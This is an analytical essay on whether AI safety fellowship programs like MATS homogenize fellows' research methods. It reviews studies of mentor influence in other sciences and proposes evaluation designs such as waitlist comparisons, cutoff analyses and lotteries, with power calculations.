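Through cohort 9.0, MATS's table shows more applicants with doctorates and fewer with bachelor's degrees, the opposite of the slow move toward less formally qualified applicants that its commentary describes. Doctorates then appear to drop sharply in cohort 10.0, but that row adds up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing from it. If all of them had doctorates, the share would be 33%, the highest of any cohort. We can't draw conclusions about education in cohort 10.0 until MATS accounts for the missing applicants.

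Among applicants with a recorded gender, the share who were women rose from 24% in cohort 7.0 to 31% in cohort 10.0, based on the counts in MATS's *C6 — Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* Men and women had broadly similar chances of admission.

Neither education nor gender measures which methods a person uses. MATS (2026) told people considering the summer 2026 cohort that there was no single "MATS profile" and that many successful fellows came from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. Fellows from many backgrounds could still arrive with the same few methods if they had all prepared by doing the same online course. A change in who applied could also make a cohort more uniform, even if admissions and training stayed the same.

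### What to record at application

To separate the effects of selection from those of training, researchers would first need to classify the methods in each applicant's earlier projects, as they would for alumni's papers. For people who apply more than once, the baseline should be their first application, so that researchers can see any changes applicants made to get in.

The researchers should also keep everything reviewers used: each rating, the relevance category, test results, the type of referee, previous training programs and every stream's ranking. The composite score alone isn't enough, because a mathematician and a software engineer can have the same total. With the full record, researchers could compare fellows with applicants who used similar methods and had similar chances of admission, rather than with everyone who applied.

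Applicants' preferences among streams can also help separate the mentors' influence from the fellows' original interests. In MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place joined their first-choice stream, and another 26 joined their second or third choice. Some fellows who wanted the same stream must therefore have ended up in different ones. If they began with similar methods and each later moved toward their own mentor's, the mentors would be the more likely cause. The comparison would still be imperfect, since mentors also chose the fellows.

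MATS already asks applicants to rank a set of AI risks. It could measure one change in framing by asking fellows to rank the same risks again at the end of the program, then checking whether their orderings had moved closer to one another or to the reference ordering. Since applicants may give the answer they think MATS wants, fellows should also answer just before the program begins. Rejected applicants would need to answer at the same times to show any shift across the whole field.

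Even a complete application file does not contain all the reasons for a decision. Mentors also rely on interviews and personal impressions, which may include a sense that an applicant thinks as they do. If mentors wrote down why they preferred one applicant to another before the program started, researchers would learn some of these reasons. Without such notes, two applicants who look identical in the data may differ in the way that led a mentor to choose one of them.

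## Studies of mentors and trainees in other sciences

Mentors and fellows choose each other, as doctoral students and their advisers do, so a trainee who works like their mentor may have worked that way before they met. Researchers who study scientific careers have far more data on this problem than alignment programs do, including databases that link hundreds of thousands of scientists to the people who trained them. These researchers have tested whether trainees resemble their mentors in topics, writing style, breadth of interests and patenting. None of the studies described here classified the methods of both mentors and trainees, so their results are only indirect evidence about methods.

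### Patenting and partly deliberate choices

In *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, Liu, Stuart and Azoulay (2017) asked whether young biomedical scientists take up patenting from their advisers. Patenting is a behavior that scientists can take up regardless of their topic or method. They argue that people choose each other for the few qualities that matter most to the relationship, and are then exposed to attitudes they didn't consider when choosing. A young biologist might choose an adviser for their subject and reputation, then discover that the adviser patents often. If trainees didn't choose advisers for their patents, a resemblance in patenting is better evidence of influence than a resemblance in subject.

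But the choice of adviser may still depend on factors that also lead to patents. Someone who does applied research is more likely to join a laboratory that patents, and more likely to patent later under any adviser. The study therefore used two versions of a two-stage model, in which the first stage predicts who trained with whom and the second predicts who patented.

One method is inverse probability weighting. The researcher first estimates each trainee's probability of joining the kind of adviser they actually joined, given what was known about them beforehand. Each trainee is then weighted in inverse proportion to that probability, so trainees who made an unlikely choice count for more. In the following invented example, 100 trainees have an applied background and 100 have a basic one.

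| Background | Adviser | Trainees | Later patented | Weight | Weighted trainees | Weighted patenters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | Patents | 80 | 32 | 1.25 | 100 | 40 |
| Applied | Doesn't patent | 20 | 6 | 5 | 100 | 30 |
| Basic | Patents | 20 | 4 | 5 | 100 | 20 |
| Basic | Doesn't patent | 80 | 8 | 1.25 | 100 | 10 |

Before weighting, 36% of trainees with a patenting adviser later patented, compared with 14% of the others, a gap of 22 percentage points. After weighting, both groups are half applied and half basic, and the figures are 30% and 20%. How trainees and advisers were matched therefore produced 12 points of the original gap, and the adviser's influence could account for the other 10. The weights correct only for recorded characteristics. If trainees with an unrecorded hope of starting a company sought out patenting advisers, the 10 points would still overstate the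 adviser's influence.

The other way uses an instrumental variable, which is something that makes people more likely to join one kind of adviser but doesn't otherwise affect whether they patent. Suppose that in some years a patenting laboratory happens to have a vacancy. In those years 60% of trainees join a patenting adviser and 22% later patent, while in other years the figures are 40% and 20%. The vacancy changed the adviser for 20% of trainees and raised patenting by 2 percentage points. Among the people whose choice depended on the vacancy, having a patenting adviser therefore raised the chance of patenting by 2/20, or 10 percentage points. This method can account for hidden ambitions if they are equally common in both kinds of year. It fails if the vacancies coincide with something else that encourages patenting, such as a boom in local biotechnology companies.

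Liu and his co-authors found with both statistical methods that advisers passed their orientation toward commercial science on to trainees, and they used qualitative research to support a causal interpretation. The methods depend on different assumptions, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. Together they are good evidence that mentors can change what trainees do, at least for a habit trainees were not looking for in a mentor.

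In alignment programs, however, mentors and fellows often choose each other partly for their methods. MATS scores applicants partly on how relevant their experience is to the streams they want, and a mentor who trains probes may look for someone who has trained probes. The argument about unsought influence applies better to other habits, such as whether researchers report failed experiments or what they count as a result. If fellows came to resemble their mentors in these habits, selection would be a less likely explanation.

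MATS's application data could supply the weights, since they include ratings, referees and preferences among streams. But weighting also works only if similar people ended up with different mentors. If an interpretability stream accepted only strong mathematicians and no other stream accepted any, no weights could separate the effect of the stream from the effect of being a strong mathematician. If only a few similar people had different mentors, the result can depend heavily on them, because a fellow who had a 1% chance of joining their stream would get a weight of 100. The three streams that dropped out before or during MATS's summer 2026 cohort might provide an instrument. If any of their fellows moved to other mentors, they probably did so for reasons unrelated to their own methods.

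### Mentors assigned at random

Random assignment avoids both sets of assumptions. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang describe an experiment in which students in an entrepreneurship class were randomly assigned mentors who either were or were not entrepreneurs. Students with entrepreneur mentors were more likely to go into entrepreneurial careers, and in particular to join an early-stage company. The effect was larger among students whose parents were not entrepreneurs.

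This study has the strongest design of those described here, and a class is much closer in length to a fellowship than a doctorate is. But the experiment measured career choice, and a mentor may find it easier to make a career attractive than to change how someone investigates a problem. The result for students' parents suggests that mentors have the most influence on people with few other examples to follow. In an alignment program, those would be fellows with no earlier research training. A study could check whether these fellows' methods move further toward their mentors' methods than those of fellows with doctorates do.

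A program could run a similar experiment without giving anyone an unsuitable mentor. When a fellow and two mentors would all be happy with either match, the program could pick the mentor at random.

### Trainees with two mentors

Many scientists have one mentor during their doctorate and another during their postdoc. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 groups of a trainee and both mentors, mostly in neuroscience. They compared the wording of abstracts that each person had published before the trainee's postdoc ended, excluding papers that the people being compared had coauthored. They counted trainees as successful if they went on to train at least one person themselves, which 60% never did.

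Trainees were more likely to succeed if their abstracts were closer to those of either mentor, but less likely to if their two mentors' work was similar. This suggests that drawing on two different bodies of work helps. In the full statistical model, similarity to the postdoctoral mentor still mattered, but similarity to the doctoral mentor added so little that the researchers dropped it.

The similarity scores come mainly from vocabulary, so they measure topic much more than method. They also can't show that mentors caused the resemblance, because trainees choose where to do postdoctoral work. Liénard and colleagues acknowledged that such choices could also explain the apparent benefit of a good postdoctoral mentor. They tested whether successful trainees move to a more prolific mentor or to a more thriving subfield, and found no significant effect of either. Other explanations remain possible,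 such as that people who can combine two subjects are more able.

One of their minor findings was that a trainee's two mentors wrote more similar abstracts than two randomly chosen researchers did, even when the random pair was equally closely related by academic descent. Trainees apparently tend to pick a second mentor who resembles the first. If fellows do the same when they go from SPAR to MATS, the second program will often reinforce what they learned in the first.

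*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) found a less clear benefit from varied mentors. It covers more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Doctoral students with several supervisors later trained more students than those with one. When the supervisors' expertise was more diverse, however, more people went on to train many students, but more also trained none. The study describes diverse mentorship as a high-risk, high-gain strategy, but it too is observational. If diverse mentorship is similarly risky in alignment, a survey of alumni who stayed in the field would miss many of the people who tried to combine unrelated approaches and failed.

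### Leaving the mentor's topic

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics from 1960 to 2017. They wanted to know whether good mentors produce successful scientists or merely attract talented students. They matched mentors who later won a prize with others who were similar on 11 attributes up to the year of the prize, including discipline, citations and number of students. They then looked at students who had graduated before the prize, so its prestige could not have attracted them.

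Students whose mentors later won a prize started out about equal to the other students. For instance, 5.1% of them and 5.3% of the others got their first job at a university in the top rank. In the final regression, having a future prizewinner as a mentor roughly doubled a student's odds of winning a prize. Ma and colleagues attribute this to tacit knowledge, such as how to select a problem or frame a question, which people pick up in person because it is hard to write down.

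In the same regression, protégés did better when their topics differed more from their mentor's, and worse when they wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor. A share ten percentage points higher went with about 24% lower odds of a prize according to the coefficient in the paper's table, or 14% lower according to the smaller coefficient in its text. These results are weaker evidence than the one about prizewinners because the matching made the mentors comparable, but not the independent and dependent protégés. Success may also lead to independence, since a scientist with a large grant has the money to change topics.

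Protégés who choose their topics independently may still adopt their mentors' framing. If mentors mainly pass on a sense of which problems are worth choosing, their protégés could work on many different topics and still judge them by the same standards. A study of alumni that measured only topics could therefore find wide variety and miss an inherited framing.

Mentors may not be the best judges of independence either. Ma and colleagues cite a 1981 study by Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron of 62 highly productive mentors. When asked to name their most successful protégés, the mentors overwhelmingly named people whose careers were nearly identical to their own. If alignment mentors judge success the same way, their ratings and references will favor fellows who resemble them.

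Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, examined more than 500,000 pairs of mentors and mentees in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each pair's papers into topics according to which papers other researchers cited together, then measured the share of a mentee's topics on which the mentor had never published. Few mentees shared no topics with their mentor. The most-cited fifth of mentees usually combined their mentor's topics with new ones. Mentees also tended to work more on their mentor's secondary topics than on the main ones, so comparing alumni only with a mentor's best-known line of research could miss much of the mentor's influence.

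This measure understates how common complete independence is, because it counts a topic as shared even if the mentor's only work on it was a joint paper with the mentee. Liénard and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding joint papers.

Xing and colleagues found that mentees had the most impact when their topics differed moderately from their mentor's. Ma's regression could not have revealed this peak, because it assumed that the benefit of difference grew at a constant rate. The peak appeared whether Xing's team measured distance by citations or by the meaning of the text. But the team's regressions explained only 16% to 20% of the variation in impact. They also included only people whose careers had lasted at least 30 years, so the data exclude mentees who moved away from their mentor's topics and soon left science.

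In chemistry and neuroscience, mentees who kept co-authoring with their mentor after the first five years had less impact, but in all three fields, mentees who shared collaborators with their mentor had more impact. *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (2026) reports that students of late-career advisers are more likely to work with their adviser's collaborators in the five years after graduation. This held after accounting for how much the adviser collaborated, except in the social sciences. Working with a mentor's collaborators does not necessarily mean using the mentor's methods, but these collaborators could keep those methods in use after the mentor has stopped supervising.

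### Breadth and writing style

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring how people work. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. They fitted the relationship

F ∼ N^β

where N is the number of papers a scientist has published and F is the number of fields those papers cover. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, which means that ten times as many papers would cover about five times as many fields. For a physicist with a β of 0.23, they would cover only 1.7 times as many.

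Among 87,840 scientists, a scientist's β tended to be similar to their main adviser's. The similarity was weaker for students whom an adviser supervised later, and for those who started their careers much later than their adviser. Lin and colleagues interpret this as advisers passing on a research style, but the comparison doesn't separate influence from matching. A student who likes to move around in their research may seek out an adviser who does the same. Students and advisers also usually share a field, and some fields may make moving around easier.

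The study also found that between 1900 and 2020, generalists, the quarter of scientists with the highest β, became rarer among newcomers to all ten disciplines it examined. Trainees copying their mentors would not by itself change the mix of generalists and specialists, just as it would not among alumni who return as mentors, so something else must have favored specialists. The study points to hiring and funding. Generalists also published fewer papers a year, which may have made it harder for them to get jobs and students.

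*Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (Manzo, 2026) compared the style of abstracts by people, mostly mathematicians, who had each written at least two papers alone. Three language models turned the abstracts into vectors. The table shows how much closer the vectors were for various pairs of authors than for an author and a random author from the same field.

| Relationship | Pairs | Manzo's main model | LUAR | StyleDistance |
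|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser and student | 2,501 | 39.9% | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Students of one adviser, same university | 6,038 | 34.2% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Students of one adviser, different universities | 8,360 | 30.4% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Same university, no such link | 57,250 | 3.2% | −1.0% | −0.6% |

The third row is the most informative because two students who trained at different universities may never have met, so their resemblance probably has something to do with the adviser. However, the adviser may have attracted or selected similar people, and students of one adviser often work on the same narrow subject. The resemblance was much smaller when measured with StyleDistance, which was trained to ignore content, than with the main model. Shared language background also matters, since unrelated authors with the same surname were 18.1% closer than random pairs when measured with the main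 model.

Manzo claims to have refuted the idea that students choose advisers who already write like them. Manzo's evidence is that students' later papers were slightly further from their adviser's style than their early papers were, with an average distance of 0.0563 instead of 0.0526. But students who began with a style like their adviser's and gradually changed it would show the same pattern. Testing the idea would require writing from before the doctorate. The drift was also small, since random pairs were about 0.08 apart and even the later papers were roughly 30% closer than that to the adviser's style.

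Researchers could adapt this design to distinguish a mentor's influence from a program's. Fellows who had the same mentor in different cohorts correspond to Manzo's students of one adviser, and fellows who had different mentors in the same cohort correspond to the people who shared only a university. If only the first group used unusually similar methods, the cause would be mentors (or how they choose fellows), and a program could reduce the similarity by recruiting more varied mentors. If both groups did, the common curriculum, fellow participants or central admissions would be more likely causes. Manzo's result for universities is a poor guide here because two people with doctorates from the same university may have been there decades apart, whereas MATS fellows in one cohort share offices and meals.

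### From a doctorate to a fellowship

Doctoral advisers have years to influence a student, while most fellowships last about three months. Fellows may pick up little of the skills that take years to learn, including much of what Ma and colleagues call tacit knowledge. But someone can learn a technique such as training a probe in a week, and the experiment with the entrepreneurship class shows that brief contact can change a career. It is therefore reasonable to expect fellows to inherit framings less strongly than doctoral students do, though they may inherit methods just as strongly.

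Fellows could be more open to influence early in their careers. *Evolution of Research Method Usage Across the Academic Careers of Library and Information Science Scholars* (2026) used software to classify scholars' methods, and describes an early period of experimenting with many methods, after which repeated practice leads to stable habits. It did not compare scholars with their mentors. If alignment researchers develop in the same way, an early fellowship could influence which habits they settle into. But some fellows already have doctorates, and for them a MATS mentor would be more like the second mentor in Liénard's study.

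The largest difference between the sciences studied and alignment training programs is how many people each mentor trains. In Liénard's data, mentors most commonly trained about one person every ten years. Neel Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows in a few years. Even weak influence on each fellow could therefore narrow the range of methods used across the field if most fellows had the same few mentors.

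Suppose that a field has 20 equally common methods. Each of a large number of fellows has a 30% chance of adopting their mentor's method, and otherwise picks one of the 20 at random. If the fellows are divided equally among m mentors who all use different methods, the effective number of methods among them is

D = 1 / (0.3²/m + (1 − 0.3²)/20)

With 20 mentors, D is 20, so the mentors' influence doesn't narrow the group. With five mentors D is 15.7, with two it is 11, and with one it is 7.4. The chance that any individual copies their mentor is the same in every case. Studies of how closely trainees resemble their mentors in large sciences can help estimate that chance, but predicting how much a small field will narrow also requires a count of its mentors and their methods.

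Mentors with many fellows may also have more influence on who becomes a mentor. Liénard and colleagues found that when a postdoctoral mentor trained one more person per decade, a trainee's odds of becoming a mentor were 8.9% higher. A similar pattern in alignment would strengthen the feedback loop in which alumni return as mentors.

Fellows may also have less reason than doctoral students to become independent of their mentors. Universities expect new professors to have their own line of research, which gives doctoral students a reason to move away from their adviser's topics. Fellows often want a job at the organization where their mentor works, and they may gain more from knowing its methods than from departing from them. The fact that successful scientists tend to leave their mentor's topics is therefore weak evidence that fellows will.

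It may be too early to see which mentors' fellows do best. In Ma's study, students of future prizewinners at first averaged fewer citations a year than the comparison students (28 versus 37) and overtook them only about ten years after graduating. No MATS alumni have been out of the program that long. A program that used alumni's early citations to decide which mentors to keep could drop the ones whose fellows would later do the most original work.

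## Comparing fellows with applicants who were not admitted

To test whether a program homogenizes its fellows, researchers need to compare them with similar people who did not take part. The best comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed admission, because they wanted the same training at the same time. If both groups start with an equally wide range of methods and the fellows' range then narrows more, the program is the likely cause.

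### Cutoffs as natural experiments

Economists have used rejected applicants to measure the effects of research grants, often with a technique called regression discontinuity, which requires a score and a cutoff. If a funder supports everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who score 69 and 70 are probably almost identical, and a slightly kinder reviewer could have changed which of them got funded. Researchers plot a later outcome, such as publications, against the score and look for a sudden jump at 70. A jump at the cutoff is hard to attribute to ability, which would more likely produce a gradual rise along the whole scale.

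*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) applied this method to training grants from the US National Institutes of Health, using all applications from 1980 to 2000, successful and unsuccessful. Receiving a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. An ordinary regression, which doesn't rely on the cutoff, gave about the same estimate.

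Funders don't always follow the scores, however. *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* examined the same training program and found that reviewers' judgments predicted good science and later independence better than the discretionary choices of staff and institute leaders did. It concluded that regression discontinuity does not fit many funding programs and needs caution. If officials rescue promising people from below the line, those who receive grants differ from those who don't, even near the cutoff. Researchers can still compare everyone just above the line with everyone just below it, whether or not they received a grant, and then calculate

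effect = (jump in the outcome) / (jump in the chance of admission)

This works well only if crossing the line makes admission much more likely.

These studies measured productivity and careers. For example, *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) examined whether the fellowships led to independent careers in federally funded biomedical research. The same designs can measure a change in methods if researchers code each person's methods instead of counting publications.

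### Why the composite score is the wrong cutoff

The composite score cutoff at MATS, the obvious one to use, only determined which applicants mentors would review. It sent about 600 people to the streams in summer 2026. MATS looked at the 14 lowest-scoring Empirical applicants who had advanced in the regular way and found that no stream had ranked any of them. The streams had not ranked any of the 892 applicants who did not advance, either. By these figures, crossing the cutoff did not change anyone's chance of being trained, so the formula above would require dividing by zero.

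Those 14 people probably did not score just above the line, though. Their composites averaged 0.06 out of 4, while the 892 who were turned away averaged 1.78. Most of the 14 must have advanced for a reason other than their scores, perhaps because they had also applied to another track.

Figures for the whole Empirical pool give a better estimate. MATS divided the pool into fifths by composite, and 58% of applicants in the second-highest fifth reached the streams. The streams ranked about one in seven of those, and nearly three-quarters of all ranked Empirical applicants received offers. Reaching the streams therefore raised the chance of an offer for applicants in this fifth by only about 10 percentage points. Dividing the estimated effect by 0.1 multiplies its margin of error by ten, so the study would need roughly 100 times as many applicants as one in which the cutoff decided admission.

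The cutoff is also not sharp. Sixteen percent of applicants in the lowest fifth reached the streams, as did about 30% of those in each of the next two fifths and almost everyone in the highest fifth.

MATS may eventually create a sharper cutoff. MATS's *B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends a strict minimum at around the 30th to 40th percentile of those who reach the streams, because it says almost nobody below that gets ranked. Its own table contradicts this, showing that streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth. A minimum at the 30th percentile would have removed 32 of the 130 ranked people in that analysis. A strict minimum would give researchers a clearer cutoff to study, but most people just above it would still not get in.

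### Offers and the waitlist

Comparing the 126 people who received offers with the 63 on the waitlist is more promising, because at least one stream wanted each of these people, but the two groups are not interchangeable. The following counts are rankings minus offers in MATS's figures for each track. Applicants could choose several tracks.

| Track chosen | Offered a place | Waitlisted |
|---|---|---|
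| Empirical | 107 (85%) | 40 (63%) |
| Theory | 36 (29%) | 39 (62%) |
| Policy & Strategy | 17 (13%) | 13 (21%) |
| Technical Governance | 20 (16%) | 5 (8%) |
| Compute Infrastructure | 6 (5%) | 8 (13%) |

Waitlisted applicants were twice as likely as fellows to have chosen Theory. If researchers simply compared the two groups two years later, they would find more experiments among the fellows and more mathematics among the others, even if the program had taught nobody anything. They should instead compare applicants ranked by the same stream, ideally the last to receive an offer and the first on the waitlist.

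The order of applicants with neighboring ranks may be close to arbitrary. A senior researcher rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers, then reassessed them some time later. The average rating barely moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. One of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average.

But a ranking that is arbitrary about ability can still favor applicants who use particular methods. A mentor who can't decide which of two applicants is better may pick the one who already uses the mentor's techniques. Researchers can check for this by classifying the methods that applicants with and without offers used before they applied. If those with offers already used methods closer to their prospective mentors' methods, researchers would need to adjust the comparison for that difference.

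Researchers should also group people by the original admission decision, even if they declined a place. Of the 126 people offered a place, 108 accepted. Those who declined may have had a job offer or a research agenda of their own, so excluding them would remove some of the most independent people from the admitted group only.

### How large a difference the study could detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest difference in averages that meets this standard is about

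2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

measured in standard deviations.

If 60% of each group publish, the study would include 76 authors with offers and 38 from the waitlist. The smallest difference it could reliably detect would then be 0.56 standard deviations, which is large. For example, if half of the waitlisted authors mainly ran experiments on language models, about 77% of the authors with offers would have to do so for the study to reliably tell the groups apart.

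Assuming that 60% of fellows publish is reasonable if researchers wait long enough. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 69% of people whose latest cohort was between 5.0 and 8.1 had published. Waitlisted applicants may publish less often, and if only 40% of them do, 25 authors remain and the detectable difference rises to 0.65.

Such a gap in publishing would also bias the result. If the program enables some fellows to publish who otherwise would not have, their counterparts on the waitlist will have no papers to compare. The published fellows and published applicants would then differ even if the original groups had been identical. Asking everyone about their recent projects, published or not, would help avoid this.

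Shared mentors weaken the test further. If m fellows share a stream and their methods have a correlation of ρ, researchers should divide the number of fellows by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three fellows per stream and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 76 authors provide only as much information as 38 independent ones. The smallest detectable difference rises to 0.64.

Testing for homogenization also requires comparing how much methods vary within each group. A program that moved every fellow toward experiments by the same amount would leave them as varied as before, while one that drew them all toward the middle could make them more alike without changing the average. Variation is harder to measure than an average. If methods lie on a single scale and follow a bell curve, a study of one cohort could detect homogenization only if the fellows' standard deviation were about 33% smaller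 than that of the waitlisted group.

Pooling cohorts helps with all of this. The table gives the smallest effects a study could detect with 80% power if every cohort is as large as summer 2026's.

| Cohorts | Authors (offered, waitlisted) | Difference in averages | With shared mentors | Reduction in spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76, 38 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 33% |
| 3 | 228, 114 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 20% |
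| 5 | 380, 190 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 16% |
| 10 | 760, 380 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 12% |

The last column ignores shared mentors, so the true figures for spread would be somewhat worse. At three cohorts a year, MATS would need a year to collect enough people to detect a 20% reduction in spread and more than three years to detect a 12% reduction, plus the time they take to publish. Even ten cohorts would be too few to detect an effect as small as the 4.63% narrowing among scientific papers that used AI. A null result from one cohort would therefore be almost no evidence that MATS does not homogenize its fellows.

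MATS has application records for five cohorts, 6.0 to 10.0, which provide some of the data for pooling. The earlier cohorts were smaller, and MATS admitted them through a less centralized process. Researchers should therefore measure the spread separately within each cohort and then average the differences between the groups. If they pooled all the fellows first, a change of mentors between cohorts would make the fellows look more varied and could hide a narrowing within each cohort.

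### Papers from before and after the program

Comparing people with their earlier selves lets a small sample reveal smaller differences. If an early measure of people's methods correlates at 0.7 with a later one, adjusting for the early measure lowers the smallest detectable difference in averages from 0.56 to 0.40.

Waitlisted applicants are still needed as a comparison group, because methods change even without training. Suppose the effective number of methods falls from 8 to 5 among fellows and from 8 to 6 among waitlisted applicants. Researchers who studied only the fellows would attribute the whole drop of three to the program. If they used difference-in-differences, which compares the changes in the two groups, they would attribute a drop of one to the program and two to whatever affected both groups.

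The comparison assumes that both groups were on the same path beforehand, and research on grants suggests this is not a safe assumption. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* compared medical researchers in Russia who won grants with rejected applicants, before and after the competition. The winners' output did not grow more than the rejected applicants' output. Combining these data with similar studies from the United States, Germany, Norway and Denmark produced a small apparent benefit, but the study attributed it to the "maturation" of young scientists who had published often before they applied, rather than to the money.

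An applicant who was already settling into the mentor's specialty can grow closer to the mentor's methods simply as their work matures. Researchers would mistake this for homogenization unless they compared fellows with waitlisted applicants who were already specializing at a similar rate. Measuring that rate requires at least two papers from before the program, because one paper shows only a starting point.

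### Mentors who withdraw

If a mentor drops out for personal reasons after applications close, researchers could compare the applicants that mentor would have supervised with applicants whom similar mentors ranked equally highly and supervised as planned.

The affected applicants may lose their place or move to another stream. Those who lose their place show what happens without the program, so they help test for homogenization. Those who move still receive the seminars, offices and company of other fellows, so they help test the mentor's influence.

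The three streams that MATS lost around the summer 2026 cohort would not be enough, because with two or three people affected in each, the study would have fewer than ten people. Only withdrawals after people had applied would count. Researchers would also need to know why each mentor left, because a mentor who has lost faith in a method may tell applicants so, which could change what they work on next.

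### A lottery for the last places

A lottery would remove the hidden differences that weaken all these comparisons. MATS could use one for only the last place in each stream. The stream would first choose the people it clearly preferred, then name two applicants it would be equally happy to take for the last place, and MATS would pick one of them at random.

If 40 streams did this, one cohort would yield 40 winners and 40 losers. If 60% of each group published, the smallest detectable difference in averages would be 0.81 standard deviations, which is larger than for the waitlist comparison. After five cohorts it would be 0.36. But chance alone would have decided who got in, so a mentor's unrecorded preferences could not explain a consistent difference between the groups.

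Ryan Kidd has opposed randomizing admissions for several reasons. Mentors volunteer their time and expect to work with the best people available. Admitting slightly worse fellows could be a serious drawback if AI will match human abilities within a few years, and the program's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are good arguments against a lottery among all strong applicants, but they are much weaker against a draw between two people whom the mentor rates equally, since neither is a better choice as far as anyone can tell. The delay is a real disadvantage, but it applies to any study of what alumni do later.

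Losing a draw might seem unfair to someone who believes they were the better candidate. The program could reduce resentment by announcing the rule before people apply and giving those who lose a certificate showing that they qualified. It could also guarantee them a place in the next cohort, but with three cohorts a year, that would leave only about four months to compare the groups, which is too short for most papers.

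### Waitlisted people who train elsewhere

People fairly often attend several programs, and those who narrowly miss admission to one have good reason to try another or apply again. If other programs teach the same methods, the waitlisted group will become more like the fellows, and the study will underestimate the effect of training.

Suppose 30% of the waitlisted group receive equivalent training elsewhere, while 86% of those with offers attend MATS. The share of people trained then differs by only 56 percentage points between the groups, so researchers would observe just over half of the true effect. They would need about three times as many people to detect it as they would if everyone had kept to their assigned group.

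Excluding waitlisted people who join other programs would make the comparison worse, because a larger share of those left would have given up on research. It is better to keep everyone, record their later training and divide the observed difference in averages by 0.56. The result would apply to people whose training depended on the MATS decision. The undivided difference would show whether MATS makes people more alike than whatever they would have done otherwise, including SPAR or ARENA. It would help someone decide whether to fund MATS, but it could be zero even if all the programs homogenize their fellows equally.

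### Applicants with no earlier papers

Early-career applicants often have nothing published, so a before-and-after study needs another baseline for them. The application is a reasonable substitute because it describes previous research and sometimes includes code or a work test.

Descriptions of past projects are better evidence than plans, because applicants may tailor a plan to the mentor they want. For applicants with no past research, a lottery is the more reliable design. It does not need a baseline, because random selection should give both groups similar starting points on average.

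### Access to private data

Outsiders can find alumni's papers, but they don't know who was on the waitlist. In its own analyses, MATS replaced people's names with codes, so only MATS or a trusted third party with the key could match applicants to their papers.

Removing names again afterward would not fully protect the applicants. A row that lists two papers on an unusual topic, with their dates, could identify their author and reveal that MATS had put them on its waitlist. A safer procedure has four steps:

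1. The party with the key collects each person's papers and removes names, acknowledgments and affiliations.
2. Coders classify the methods without knowing who received an offer.
3. The same party adds the admission decisions and calculates the results.
4. It publishes only totals for groups large enough to conceal any one person.

Past applicants submitted their information only for an admission decision, so MATS would need their consent or another documented legal basis to use it in a study of their later careers. For future cohorts, asking for consent on the application form would be enough, provided applicants answer before they learn the decision. If MATS asked afterward, disappointed applicants might refuse more often, which would make the waitlisted group unrepresentative.

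A program that controls the data could also try several analyses and publish the most flattering one, or none. To prevent this, it could publish a dated plan of its measures, categories and comparisons before anyone looks at the results.

### Studies that programs have run or planned

No program appears to have done such a study. An evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety training programs, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA and the Anthropic Fellows Program, and found that none had published a comparison group, a follow-up of rejected applicants or a randomized trial. The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity study pooled across programs, with full-time work in AI safety 18 months after the admission decision as the main outcome. For MATS, that study would have to use the streams' rankings instead of the composite score.

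Most existing evidence comes from participants. In its analysis of the 2025 alumni survey, MATS cautions that alumni's accounts of what the program did for them are subjective and "not a controlled estimate". AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* surveyed and tracked participants, and estimated that 5-10% of them plausibly become AI safety researchers. It also warned that some of those people might have entered the field anyway, since the camp attracts people who are already interested.

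According to Kidd, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving has conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but has not released them. ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, has said it will try to follow up with rejected applicants for its next cohort. Its existing impact assessment, like the auditor's proposal, concerns careers, so testing for homogenization would also require collecting and coding work by both participants and rejected applicants.
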